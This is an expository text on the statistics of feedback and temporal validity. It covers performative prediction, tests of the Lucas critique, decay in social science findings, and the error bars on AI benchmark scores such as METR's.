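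Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022), in *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, studied the opposite case, in which each round may supply only one observation but the number of rounds grows without limit. The analyst adjusts her estimate after each observation, in smaller and smaller steps, and reports the average of all her estimates. For a simple mean, the variance of that average after T rounds is about Σ/[T(1 − g)²].

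The direction of the feedback now matters. With g = −0.5, a forecast that is too high leads to a low price, so the errors tend to cancel, and T rounds give as much information as about 2.25T independent observations from a market that does not react. With g = 0.8, the errors reinforce one another, and 20 rounds give less information than one such observation. Fybish and Susnjak give medical examples of both directions. A hospital that predicts a patient will return may arrange follow-up care that prevents it. Doctors who predict a patient will die may withdraw treatment that would have prevented the death.

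Cutler and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the long run without stronger assumptions about how people respond. But their illustration used a million rounds, and they acknowledge that in practice each round means using an estimate and waiting for people to adapt. Gao and colleagues add that this earlier work gives no procedure for estimating the variance from data.

A yearly series with 20 observations therefore fits neither theory, because it has too few observations per round for one and too few rounds for the other. If the response is a straight line and never changes, the one-dimensional rule still holds exactly, and the economist's forecasts form a first-order autoregression with ρ = g. She can then estimate g from the series, but estimates of autocorrelation from short series are too low on average. If the true value is 0.8, her estimates from 20 rounds will average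 about 0.63. An interval corrected with g = 0.63 would have about 87 per cent coverage, which is better than 76 but well short of 95.

### When the sample reacts differently from everyone else

So far, each round has drawn a new sample from the whole population that reacted. Organisations often try a model on a small group first, and that group may react differently from everyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, imagine a company that tests a navigation app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. They ask how much worse the model could do after release than it did in the trial.

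In the worst case, the trial drivers' response makes the predictions come true, while other drivers react against them. Suppose the app predicts that 60 per cent of drivers will take a bridge. The trial drivers trust it, and 60 per cent of them do. After the release, other drivers avoid the expected congestion and only 40 per cent take the bridge. The model had no error in the trial and an error of 20 points afterwards, and refitting it to the trial data would only have confirmed the mistake. This is the most extreme case the assumptions allow. It was not observed among real drivers, and people in a trial will often react much as others do.

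The guarantees of error bars weaken as a larger share of the sample reacts. A bigger sample reduces ordinary sampling error, but it does not reduce the error from the reaction if the same proportion of people change. The guarantees can also weaken with each refit, because the changes may build on one another.

Using German employment records, Rodemann and colleagues found that 1,816 of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, about 3 per cent, had a change in at least one recorded characteristic 14 days later. They treated these changes as reactions to a model that predicts long unemployment. With 95 per cent confidence, the refitted model's average loss in the wider population would exceed its loss in the sample by at most 0.3. Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this limit and the reactions for 0.29.

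That guarantee is loose. Under the logarithmic loss used here, a forecaster who gave everyone a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69. If the model's loss were 0.5 in the sample, the guarantee would allow a loss of 0.8 in the population, which is worse than giving everyone a 50 per cent chance. The 3 per cent reaction was also not measured, because the records include no predictions that officials acted on. Rodemann and colleagues present the exercise only as an illustration.

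They advise releasing the model fitted before anyone in the sample reacted, and using the later rounds only to estimate how many people will react. Suppose 100 trial users go through five rounds, in which 10, 14, 8, 12 and 16 of them change their behaviour. The worst round alone gives an upper limit of 22 per cent for the share of the population that will react. Pooling all five rounds lowers the limit to 14 per cent. But the pooled formula assumes 500 independent observations, and these came from the same 100 people, so the true limit is probably higher. Neither limit is reliable if the trial users differ from the company's other customers.

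Whether refitting helps depends on who supplies the later data. In the loan simulations, each round sampled from everyone who was reacting, so refitting moved the estimate towards the point that was stable for them. The interval from a single fit missed that point too often with mild feedback and almost always with strong feedback. The advice to keep the first model applies when each round returns to the same trial group. Refitting then moves the estimate towards the point that is stable for that group, which may be further from the right answer for everyone else than the first estimate was.

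## Can a test show that a pattern broke because people adapted?

If people adapt to a policy or a published estimate, relations in the old data may stop holding. An analyst can look for this with a test for a structural break, fitting the relation separately to the years before and after the change and checking whether the two fits differ by more than chance would explain. Macroeconomists have argued for about fifty years over what such tests show. Their series are short, often a few decades of quarterly figures, and describe firms and households that try to anticipate what the government will do.

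### Relations that survive a change of policy

An engineer could drive a car along a flat, dry road and record its top speed at each throttle position. The results might fit a curve almost perfectly, but the curve would no longer predict the car's top speed once part of the engine wore out. *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* uses this example to explain autonomy, the degree to which a relation still holds when other parts of the system change. The laws of friction and thermodynamics behind the curve have far more autonomy than the curve itself because they also hold for a worn engine.

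Haavelmo took the idea from the economist Ragnar Frisch. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) recounts Frisch's 1938 complaint that Tinbergen's equations showed only how economic variables had moved together. Frisch also thought that more autonomous relations would be harder to observe. In 1953 Jacob Marschak warned that a policy could change the structure of the economy, but he expected few policies to do so.

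Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the problem was general. Firms and households act on their expectations, which depend on the government's policy rule. The coefficients of an equation estimated under one rule therefore reflect that rule. If the government adopts another rule and people understand it, the coefficients change too. This can happen even if nobody is trying to influence the figures, as a school does when it coaches pupils for a league table. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

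One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as if firms expected every change in the credit to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to buy now. For a credit that typically lasts one year and then stays off for five, Lucas calculated that switching it on would raise the amount of equipment firms want about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied.

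Another example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product before they see prices in general. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller partly mistakes this for higher demand for their product and produces more. Suppose output rises by half a per cent for each percentage point of unexpected inflation, and people expect 2 per cent inflation. In a year with 4 per cent inflation, output is 1 per cent above trend. A government might aim for 4 per cent every year, hoping to keep output above trend. Once people expect 4 per cent, output returns to trend. The line relating output to inflation has the same slope as before, but it has moved down by one percentage point of output.

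Lucas exempted short-term forecasting from his criticism, because forecasters were already coping with drifting coefficients. They re-estimated their equations often and adjusted them after a run of errors. Faced with Keynes's dilemma, they had also chosen the shorter series, rarely using data from before 1947 although annual figures from 1929 were readily available.

### The missing evidence

Most economists accepted the argument, but evidence for it was hard to find. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched a large citation index for every article that cited Lucas's paper and found almost none that supported the critique with data. They also described studies that seemed to refute it, including their own analysis of the demand for money in Britain. These studies tested for "super exogeneity" by checking whether a relation stayed constant while the policy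 process changed.

American monetary policy offered a good test case. To bring down inflation, the Federal Reserve under its new chairman Paul Volcker changed how it operated in October 1979. The economist John Taylor estimated that it raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation from 1960 to 1979, and by 1.53 points from 1987 to 1997. If Lucas was right, equations that explain inflation and output by their own past values should have stopped fitting the data at some point between those two periods.

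Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, looked for this breakdown in 128 quarters of data, from 1966 to 1997. They compared a backward-looking model of that kind with forward-looking models, which economists had designed to survive policy changes by explicitly including people's expectations. Assuming a break in 1979, they could not reject stability for the backward-looking model (p = 0.35). They rejected it overwhelmingly for the simplest forward-looking model, and at p = 0.0015 for a version with autocorrelated errors.

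These results are a problem for the forward-looking models but weaker evidence against Lucas. The simplest model fitted so badly that its predictions of inflation had a correlation of −0.75 with actual inflation, even in the period used to estimate it. It failed the test only because the average levels of inflation and output had shifted. The p-value of 0.0015 came from a large-sample formula, and it rose to 0.11 when Estrella and Fuhrer simulated the test in samples as short as theirs. They also pointed out that a backward-looking model could be stable because the policy changes were too modest to matter, or because people do form their expectations from past values.

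### Economies in which the critique is true

A third possibility is that the relations did change and the tests failed to detect it. To check this, economists simulated economies in which people's expectations respond to policy, changed the policy rule halfway through, and counted how often standard tests detected the change. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) found that the critique mattered quantitatively in its simulated economy, but that the super-exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples.

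Rudebusch (2002) thought Lindé's model was too unlike the American economy, so in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* he used models closer to the data. He generated 120 quarters under one policy rule and 120 under another, 5,000 times for each combination of model and rules. He then applied the Chow test, which compares the unexplained variation left by separate fits to the two periods with that left by a single fit to both. People in his simulations recognised the new rule at once, and the test used the correct date. Even so, the median rejection rate across combinations was 6 per cent at the 5 per cent level, barely higher than if nothing had changed. The highest rate was 15.8 per cent. When he roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on output, one case reached 45 per cent, but the others stayed below 23 per cent.

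Rudebusch concluded that the test was not at fault, because the coefficients had hardly moved. In one of his models, the persistence of inflation (the sum of the coefficients on its past values) varied by only 0.04 across six policy rules. On this view, the critique is true but often unimportant, and an analyst could safely use the old equations for policy changes similar to past ones.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, gave a different explanation. Rudebusch had raised the estimated response to inflation in some of the early rules to 1.1, because his method required a stable economy. Lubik and Surico used 0.4 for the early period and 1.5 for the later one. When a central bank raises its interest rate by less than the rise in inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, so people spend more, and expecting higher inflation can cause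 it. The stricter rule prevents this. In their simulations, switching to that rule changed the coefficients and also made the economy much less volatile. The typical size of the unexplained quarterly movements in inflation fell from 1.55 to 0.65.

The Chow test assumes equal noise in both periods. It pools the two, which here gives a typical movement of about 1.25, so it overstates the noise in the calm later period by a factor of nearly two. Lubik and Surico repeated the test with a correction for the change in variance. They set the thresholds by simulation so that each test would reject stability 5 per cent of the time if policy had not changed.

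| Simulated change in policy | Quarters before and after | Relation tested | Breaks detected, equal variance assumed | Breaks detected, variance allowed to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to inflation from 0.4 to 1.5 | 82 and 61 | Output | 3% | 17% |
| | | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| | | Interest rate | 91% | 94% |
| Same change, longer series | 150 and 150 | Output | 3% | 12% |
| | | Inflation | 19% | 78% |
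| Response from 1.5 to 2.5 | 82 and 61 | Output | 6% | 16% |
| | | Inflation | 10% | 23% |

The uncorrected test easily detected the change in the central bank's behaviour but almost always missed the public's response. An analyst would have concluded that policy had changed but people had not adapted, when in every simulation they had. The correction and the longer series both helped a lot for inflation but little for output, probably because policy had little effect on output in this model, so Rudebusch's explanation seems right for output. The correction also helped less when policy was strict throughout, as in the last two rows, so the size of the effect depends on what one believes about policy in the 1970s.

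Lubik and Surico then applied the tests to actual American data from 1960 to 2005. The uncorrected tests detected no break in the equations for output and inflation, but the corrected tests detected a break in both.

### One shift in twenty years

These simulations had at least 143 observations, but many social series have about 20. Suppose the school in the earlier example, whose results have a standard deviation of 3 points, adopts a new policy after ten years that raises its underlying pass rate by 3 points. The analyst subtracts the average of the first ten years from the average of the last ten. If the years were independent, this difference would have a standard error of 1.34 points, and a test at the 5 per cent level would detect the shift 61 per cent of the time. With ρ = 0.6, each ten-year average is only about as precise as an average of three independent results. The standard error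 rises to 2.28 points and the detection rate falls to 26 per cent, even though the analyst knows the date of the shift, the variance and ρ.

A more elaborate test that gives extra weight to the jump between years 10 and 11 would detect 34 per cent of such shifts. But it relies on the whole change happening at once, and people often adapt gradually. An analyst comparing averages would need about 120 years of results to detect 80 per cent of such shifts, or 32 years if the results were independent.

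Low power also makes analysts overestimate the size of the breaks they find. The true rise is 3 points, but a measured rise must exceed 4.5 points to be significant, so any rise the test detects will look at least 1.5 times as large as it is.

An analyst who ignores the dependence detects more of the shifts, about 57 per cent, but also reports a break in 25 per cent of series that have none. Estimating the dependence from the data only partly solves this. Estrella and Fuhrer found in simulations that a commonly used test, similar to Chow's, gave false alarms 17 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5, even with 100 observations.

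### Searching for the date

Often nobody knows when people adapted, or whether they did so before the policy took effect. The analyst can try every possible date and keep the one with the largest difference. In a 20-year series, leaving at least three years on each side gives 15 candidate dates. If the 15 tests were independent, at least one would cross the ordinary 5 per cent threshold 54 per cent of the time in a series with no break. The tests overlap heavily, so the true figure is lower, but the analyst still needs a stricter threshold.

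The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out such thresholds for large samples in 1993. For a single shift in the mean, searching the middle 70 per cent of a series raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3. In the school example, the difference at the true date would exceed this higher threshold only about 5 per cent of the time, or 22 per cent if the years were independent. The search would detect a few more shifts but wrongly date them to neighbouring years.

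A test that has to search for the date of a break can miss a real one. The Federal Reserve is known to have changed its behaviour in 1979, and when Estrella and Fuhrer supplied that date, one of their tests found a break in a simple version of the policy rule (p = 0.046). When the same test had to search for the date, it found no significant break (p = 0.21), and the most likely date was 1975. Searching also protects against assuming the wrong date. The backward-looking model that had seemed stable around 1979 showed a break in 1983 when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for one (p = 0.019).

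### A break without a cause

A test that finds a break at the right date shows that the relation changed, but people's adaptation is only one possible reason. Lucas himself noted that some drift in coefficients has other causes, such as new technology. Goutsmedt and colleagues describe how Keynesian economists, including Lawrence Klein and Alan Blinder, doubted that changed expectations explained why inflation and unemployment had risen together in the 1970s.

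The calmer American economy after the early 1980s has two rival explanations, good policy and the good luck of smaller economic shocks. Lubik and Surico simulated both. The standard deviation of inflation fell by 67 per cent with better policy and by 65 per cent with smaller shocks, so we cannot tell them apart from that fall alone. But the persistence of inflation fell from 0.69 to 0.29 with better policy, close to what other studies had found in the real data, and rose slightly, from 0.30 to 0.33, with smaller shocks.

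That comparison favours the policy explanation, but only over the other scenario they simulated. Shocks that became shorter-lived as well as smaller might also have reduced persistence. This kind of evidence is also fragile in short series, because it relies on estimates of autocorrelation.

The timing of a break does not by itself show that people adapted to a new policy. Lubik and Surico dated the breaks to 1980 for the policy rule, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output, which is the order one would expect if people had adapted. But the Federal Reserve changed its policy because inflation was high, and whatever drove inflation up could also have changed people's behaviour, producing the same sequence. The same problem arises when a school changes its teaching after a bad year.

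### When a test finds no break

In the school example, the test misses a real shift of 3 points 74 per cent of the time and correctly finds nothing in 95 per cent of stable series. A non-significant result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.74, or about 1.3, in favour of no shift. After seeing one, an analyst who thought a shift of that size as likely as not should be 56 per cent confident that there was none. If the years were independent, she should be 71 per cent confident. A significant result would be much more informative, raising her confidence in a shift from 50 to 84 per cent, provided she had the right value of ρ.

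The same null result is better evidence against large shifts, because the test would detect a shift of 6.4 points 80 per cent of the time. The analyst can show this by reporting an interval for the shift instead of a verdict of stability. If the two ten-year averages are equal, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 4.5 points to a rise of 4.5. This interval rules out a collapse but is compatible with a change larger than many education policies achieve.

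Even a powerful test covers only the changes that have already happened. Estrella and Fuhrer stress that a relation that held through past policy changes may still fail under a new kind of change. Rudebusch, who thought the critique mattered little for the policies he examined, gives the same warning. If a school's results stayed steady when league tables switched from one measure to another, that is little evidence of what teachers would do if their pay depended on the results.

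## Do findings about people hold at later times?

Anyone who uses a finding about people has to apply it after the study has ended. Temporal validity is the degree to which a finding from one time holds at a later time. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have each argued about how far anyone can generalize beyond the years covered by the data.

### Keynes and Tinbergen on a uniform environment

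In 1939 the League of Nations published Tinbergen's statistical study of why investment rises and falls. Keynes reviewed it in *Official Papers* (1939) and asked whether its equations were meant only to describe the past or also to support claims about the future. For claims about the future, he thought the most important condition was that the environment, apart from the factors in the equation, stayed uniform over time. He suggested splitting the period into shorter ones and checking whether the results were reasonably similar. He complained that Tinbergen had fitted about forty pre-war years together without asking whether separate decades would give widely different coefficients.

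Tinbergen (1940) replied in *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Reply* that he had split his periods, and listed the pages. Neither Keynes nor Tinbergen discussed how much the decades would differ by chance. Suppose that forty independent years give a coefficient of 1 with a standard error of 0.25, which is a strong result. The estimate from each decade alone would have a standard error of about 0.5. Even if nothing had changed, the gap between the largest and smallest of the four estimates would average about 1.03, and two chosen decades would have to differ by about 1.4 for the difference to be significant. Widely different coefficients would therefore not have proved Keynes right, and the coefficients could have looked similar even if there had been a large change.

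Splitting the period also can't show the effect of something that hardly varied. Tinbergen found that interest rates had little influence on investment, but he acknowledged that this might be because the rates had changed little. Keynes pointed out that such data may not show what a sharper change would do.

Tinbergen thought one could draw conclusions about the near future if there was no reason to expect people and firms to start reacting differently. Even if something did change, he thought, an analyst could often work out which relations it affected. For example, a new tariff would change the supply of certain imports but not the demand for them. Keynes (1940), in *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Comment*, asked how the method would deal with people who expected change. This is a serious problem for Tinbergen's example because buyers who expect a tariff may stock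 up before it begins, which changes demand too. Lucas later generalized this objection.

### Theories that people can read

Gergen (1973), in *Social Psychology as History*, argued that theories of social behaviour mostly reflect the time in which psychologists write them. One reason he gave was that culture changes. For instance, the factors that predicted political activism early in the Vietnam War differed from those that predicted it later. His more unusual argument was that psychology changes the behaviour it describes, because people learn about its theories.

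Gergen described three ways this could happen. First, psychologists' descriptions often imply approval or disapproval, so women who read that women are easily influenced might compensate until the difference disappeared or reversed. Second, knowledge gives people more options. Experiments at the time suggested that groups made riskier decisions after a discussion, and people who knew this could correct for it. Third, people who value their freedom may resist being predictable. Gergen concluded that a strong theory might fail sooner than a weak one, because it gives others more power over the people it describes.

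Psychologists could try to include these reactions in a theory, but people could react to that theory too. Gergen gave the example of parents who pretend not to care what their child does, hoping the child will then do what they want. The child may recognize the tactic and refuse.

Most of these examples are hypothetical. Questionnaires have small average effects on health behaviour, which also suggests that merely hearing about a theory usually changes people little. Gergen's argument is stronger where people can gain by acting on what they learn.

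Manis (1975), in *Comment on Gergen's "Social Psychology as History"*, replied that the processes behind social behaviour may be fairly stable even though the material they operate on varies endlessly. The psychologist Barry Schlenker took a similar position. According to Berg (1979), in *Crisis or Quandary in Social Psychology*, Schlenker thought that the Vietnam example was too specific, because specific findings should be expected to vary, and that a general theory would describe what happens under different historical conditions. He suggested that lasting regularities might include people's habit of comparing themselves with others.

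Gergen answered that such abstract regularities predict very little. Even if we know that people compare themselves with others, we still don't know whom they will choose for comparison or what they will do next. Gergen (1976) added in *Social Psychology, Science And History* that a theory becomes untestable if its supporters add conditions whenever it fails.

Berg imagined a 1965 finding that educated people were less authoritarian, which researchers could not reproduce in 1985. A defender could say that education reduced authoritarianism under the conditions of 1965 but not those of 1985. But the original finding might equally have been false, or something in 1985 might have hidden a relation that still existed. Someone could cite "historical conditions" to excuse any failure to reproduce a finding. Berg also thought that the dispute could not be settled even in principle, because processes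 that have been stable so far could still change, and something stable could lie beneath any amount of variation.

Another reply, *Is Social Psychology Really Different?*, pointed out that testing a general theory in any science requires assumptions about local conditions. That is true, but researchers can't recreate the social conditions of 1965 the way a chemist can usually recreate those of an old experiment. Schlenker's approach is most convincing when the theorist names the relevant condition in advance. If a theorist predicts that education reduces authoritarianism only where schools encourage debate, researchers can test this by comparing countries in the same year instead of waiting for conditions to change.

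### Generalisations with a half-life

The American psychologist Cronbach (1975) had found that the effects of a situation depend on the person in complex ways, and asked whether social science should try to reduce behaviour to laws. Hogarth (1985), in *Why Bother with Experiments?*, quotes his conclusion that "generalizations decay". A finding may describe the present well, later explain little of the variation between people, and eventually be of only historical interest. Cronbach compared this decay to a half-life, which he expected to be shorter in systems more open to outside influence. Propositions about atoms stay true for a long time because atoms behave steadily, but few social phenomena are isolated enough to behave that way.

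A correlation that has weakened over time is easy to mistake for one that has disappeared. If a trait has a correlation of 0.4 with some behaviour, and the correlation halves every ten years, then after ten years it is 0.2 and the share of variation it explains has fallen from 16 to 4 per cent. A study of 47 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the original correlation but a 27 per cent chance of detecting the later one. Most researchers who repeated the study at its original size would therefore find no significant correlation, although half of it remained.

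A half-life also implies steady decay, whereas many social changes are sudden. Hogarth's explanation allows for both steady and sudden decay. He thought findings decay because causes work only under certain conditions, as a match lights only if there is oxygen, and researchers rarely know all the conditions. Cronbach wanted researchers to describe each setting carefully and generalise late. Hogarth agreed about careful description but thought early generalisations were useful as working hypotheses.

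A more recent commentary, *Is generalization decay a fundamental law of psychology?* (2024), suggests treating decay as a law-like fact about behaviour rather than a problem to solve, partly because all behavioural data come from a tiny part of human history. But this also weakens the case for such a law, which would itself be a generalisation about people from those same few decades.

### When the target is in the future

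Researchers have methods for applying a result from one place to another. If a training scheme raised earnings in one town, an analyst can reweight the results to match the ages and education of people in a second town. This works if the first town had people of every relevant kind, and if no other difference between the towns affects the result.

Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that these methods cannot be relied on when the target is in the future, as it always is for anyone using a finding. Nobody has data from the future, which will contain conditions that no earlier study could have included. For example, government censorship used to secure favourable media coverage. Munger argues that censorship stopped working once enough people had camera phones and internet access, as the Arab Spring uprisings of the early 2010s showed. A study from the 1990s could not have adjusted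 for smartphones, however many people it covered.

Munger thinks the problem is minor in subjects that change slowly compared with the pace of research, but it is much worse for online behaviour. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, he discusses a set of large experiments that academics and Meta ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. In one, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of an order chosen by an algorithm. Instagram switched to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, so by the time the results appeared in 2023, the experiment could no longer be repeated on the platform it had studied.

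Munger also separates changes in the mix of people from changes in how the same people react. For example, if only the mix of voters changes, an analyst can adjust old estimates of the advantage that politicians gain from already holding office, as long as no new group of voters has appeared. If voters start to react differently, researchers have to measure the advantage again. That is slow for American presidential elections, which provide only ten observations in 40 years.

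In *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) summarise a later version of Munger's argument: applying a finding elsewhere requires knowledge of the target, the target is in the future, and we cannot have knowledge of the future. They agree that this would be troubling if research had to guarantee that an effect would carry over. But they think Munger asks for too much, because he describes an "agnostic" analyst who makes no strong assumptions, and even a randomised experiment needs some, usually including that treating one person does not affect another. We expect a light switch to work tomorrow because we understand its mechanism, and they think knowledge of people's goals and circumstances can justify similar expectations. Many changes are adaptations that a researcher who understands the incentives may be able to foresee.

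This is a good reply to the claim that prediction is impossible in general. Munger's third step is also too strong, since most people who will vote in ten years are already alive and their ages are known. But a theory of incentives needs testing as much as the finding it supports, since some forward-looking economic models have failed stability tests.

Jang and colleagues also argue that a finding can be valuable even if its numbers don't hold later. The germ theory of disease, for example, leads doctors to look for a microorganism, which is useful even though some diseases have other causes. This is a fair defence of doing the research, but such a finding is less useful to a ministry that has to decide how much to spend on a scheme next year.

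### How fast does the population change?

An analyst who expects the future to differ from the present can try to limit how much this affects the conclusions. Jang and colleagues mention distributionally robust learning, a family of methods designed for the worst case among all populations within a chosen distance of the present one. One simple measure of distance is the share of the present population that would have to be replaced with other kinds of people to produce the future one.

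Suppose a tutoring scheme raises a pass rate by 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of ± 2, and its average effect on any kind of pupil lies between a loss of 10 points and a gain of 20. Replacing a share d of the pupils can then change the average effect by at most 30 × d points. If the mix of pupils changes by 1 per cent a year, the analyst must add 0.3 points to each side of the interval each year.

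| Assumed change in the mix of pupils per year | Interval after 5 years | Interval after 10 years | Years until the interval reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.25 to 7.75 | 1.5 to 8.5 | 20 |
| 1% | 1.5 to 8.5 | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 0 to 10 | −3 to 13 | 5 |

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed rate. An analyst could estimate it from past changes in pupils' recorded characteristics, but this assumes that the population will keep changing at the same rate, which is Hume's problem again. The records also omit anything nobody thought to measure, as in Munger's smartphone example. The calculation covers only changes in the mix of pupils. If the same kind of pupil starts to benefit less, perhaps because schools adopt the best parts of the scheme for all pupils, the interval needs to be wider still.

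Repeating the study would measure both kinds of change together, but imprecisely. Two studies ten years apart, each with an interval of ± 2, would estimate the change in the effect to within ± 2.8 points, or 0.28 points a year. That is nearly as large as the yearly allowance in the table's middle row. It may be more honest to reverse the calculation and report how fast the population would have to change before the finding could no longer hold, so that readers can judge whether that rate is plausible.

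### Findings repeated decades later

Gergen thought the results of Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience depended on the attitudes to authority of their time. In the early 1960s Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In one version, 33 of 40 volunteers (82.5 per cent) continued after 150 volts, when the other person first demanded to be released. The psychologist Jerry Burger repeated the experiment up to that point in 2006, and 28 of 40 (70 per cent) were ready to continue. Obedience had clearly not disappeared, but it could have weakened a good deal, since the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a rise of about 6 percentage points to a fall of about 31.

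Repeats of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments have produced conflicting results. In the 1950s Asch asked American students to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students gave that answer too in about 37 per cent of those trials. In 1980 Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer reported that British students had done so in only one of 396 trials, and suggested that the effect had been a product of its time. But in 2023 Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader reported a rate of 33 per cent in Switzerland. An analyst with only the first two results would probably have concluded that the effect had died out. The three studies also differed in country and in the students they recruited, so we can't tell from them how conformity changed in any one population. However, a 1996 review of 133 studies by Rod Bond and Peter Smith found that conformity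 in the United States had declined since the 1950s.

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described regular patterns in how people choose between gambles. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated their questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reported in 2020 that 12 of the 13 main contrasts still held, though some were weaker. Hogarth had noted in 1985 that two unpublished studies contradicted one of Kahneman and Tversky's predictions when the payoffs changed in size. The patterns seem to have changed less over four decades than they did when the task changed, which supports Hogarth's emphasis on conditions rather than the passage of time.

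These experiments are famous, and researchers may be more likely to repeat findings they still find believable. Census data provide a broader test. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, which creates a natural experiment on the effects of a larger family. Munger describes a study by Rajeev Dehejia and colleagues that used this experiment in 166 combinations of country and year, covering 12 million people. With data from more than 50 of these combinations, their models could generally predict the effect in another without systematic error. Individual predictions still had errors that did not shrink as the samples grew. The models also needed information about conditions in the place and year they were predicting, and would have failed if a government had begun to enforce a two-child limit.

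That evidence counts against the strongest form of Munger's argument, but few questions have nearly as much data. Munger also cites work by Mark Rosenzweig and Christopher Udry, who found that several prominent studies had collected their data in a single year with unusually high rainfall, which inflated the effects they reported. Such a study can have thousands of participants but still include only one year's weather.

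### Decay or an original false positive

When a later study fails to find an effect, the effect may have faded or may never have existed. The length of time between the studies can help distinguish the two. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies that three journals had published in 2008. Significant effects appeared in 97 per cent of the original studies but only 36 per cent of the repeats, and the average effect in the repeats was about half as large. A few years seem too short for society to have changed that much, so selective publication and chance are more likely explanations for most of the difference.

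Jay Van Bavel and colleagues then had raters judge how much each topic was likely to depend on time, culture or place. Topics with higher ratings were somewhat less likely to replicate (a correlation of −0.23). But Yoel Inbar pointed out that social psychology had both higher ratings and fewer successful replications than cognitive psychology, and that the link largely disappeared within each field. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that changed conditions caused the failed replications.

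How to interpret a single failure to replicate a finding years later depends on how credible the original finding was. Suppose that only 10 per cent of the hypotheses in a field are true, and that the original study had a 35 per cent chance of detecting a true effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. Suppose also that a fifth of real effects disappear within 20 years, and that a study done after 20 years, with 80 per cent power, finds nothing. There is then a 78 per cent chance that the original finding was a false positive, a 12 per cent chance that the effect was real but has disappeared, and a 10 per cent chance that it still exists and the later study missed it.

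If an independent repeat soon after the original, also with 80 per cent power, had found the effect, the probability of a false positive would have fallen to 18 per cent and that of real decay would have risen to 45 per cent. These figures assume that the two early studies do not share a mistake and that the analysts didn't choose their methods to suit the result. Keynes raised the worry about choice of methods in 1940, when he asked whether seventy statisticians in separate rooms would reach the same answer from the same data.

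A finding can also hold for years even though its explanation is wrong. Hogarth retells a story by the physician Lewis Thomas about a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. He went from bed to bed without washing his hands, and many of the patients he diagnosed developed typhoid a week or so later because he had infected them.

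## What can a few years of AI test results say about a trend?

Charts of AI progress usually have one point for each model, and few go back further than 2019. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives new models about 230 tasks, mostly in software. It runs each task six times per model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so one point on its chart summarises well over a thousand attempts.

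An AI evaluation has three sample sizes: the number of runs per task, the number of tasks in the test, and the number of models tested over time. More runs or tasks make one model's score more precise, but they add no points to the trend. A trend line through ten models is based on ten observations, however thoroughly each model was tested.

### The error in one model's score

Running a model on the same tasks again soon adds little information, because models are fairly consistent. METR found that, of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

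Suppose a test has 100 independent tasks like these, and the model has a 50 per cent chance of success on each task in the mixed third. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is (B + W/K)/n, where B is the variance of the success rate between tasks (here 0.167) and W is the average variance between runs of the same task (here 0.083). Running each task more times reduces only the W/K term.

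| Tasks | Runs of each task | Total runs | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 4.1 points |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 2.0 points |

If someone cares only about these 100 tasks, B drops out and six runs give a standard error of 1.2 points. But people usually want to know how well a model writes software in general, and these tasks are only a sample of that work.

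Real tests also contain groups of similar tasks. METR's tasks come from about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each, and a model that solves one task in a family will probably solve others. Dependent years in a school's results cause the same problem. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended clustered standard errors, which social scientists already used for pupils within schools. The ordinary formula squares each task's deviation from the average score and adds up the squares. The clustered formula adds up the deviations within each family before squaring, so the standard error is larger when tasks in a family deviate in the same direction. If every family has m tasks whose scores have a correlation of r, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. With r = 0.5, 240 tasks in families of three give about the same precision as 120 independent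 tasks.

METR explained in a March 2026 analysis of its methods that it accounts for task families by resampling. It repeatedly draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the result each time to see how much it varies.

An estimate of the difference between two models can be more precise than either model's score, because both models attempt the same tasks. Suppose each score has a standard error of 4.2 points, and the models' scores across tasks have a correlation of 0.7. If the analyst treats the scores as unrelated, their difference has a standard error of 6.0 points, and a gap of 8 points could easily be chance. If the analyst instead subtracts one model's score from the other's on each task and averages the differences, the standard error is 3.3 points, and the same gap is statistically significant.

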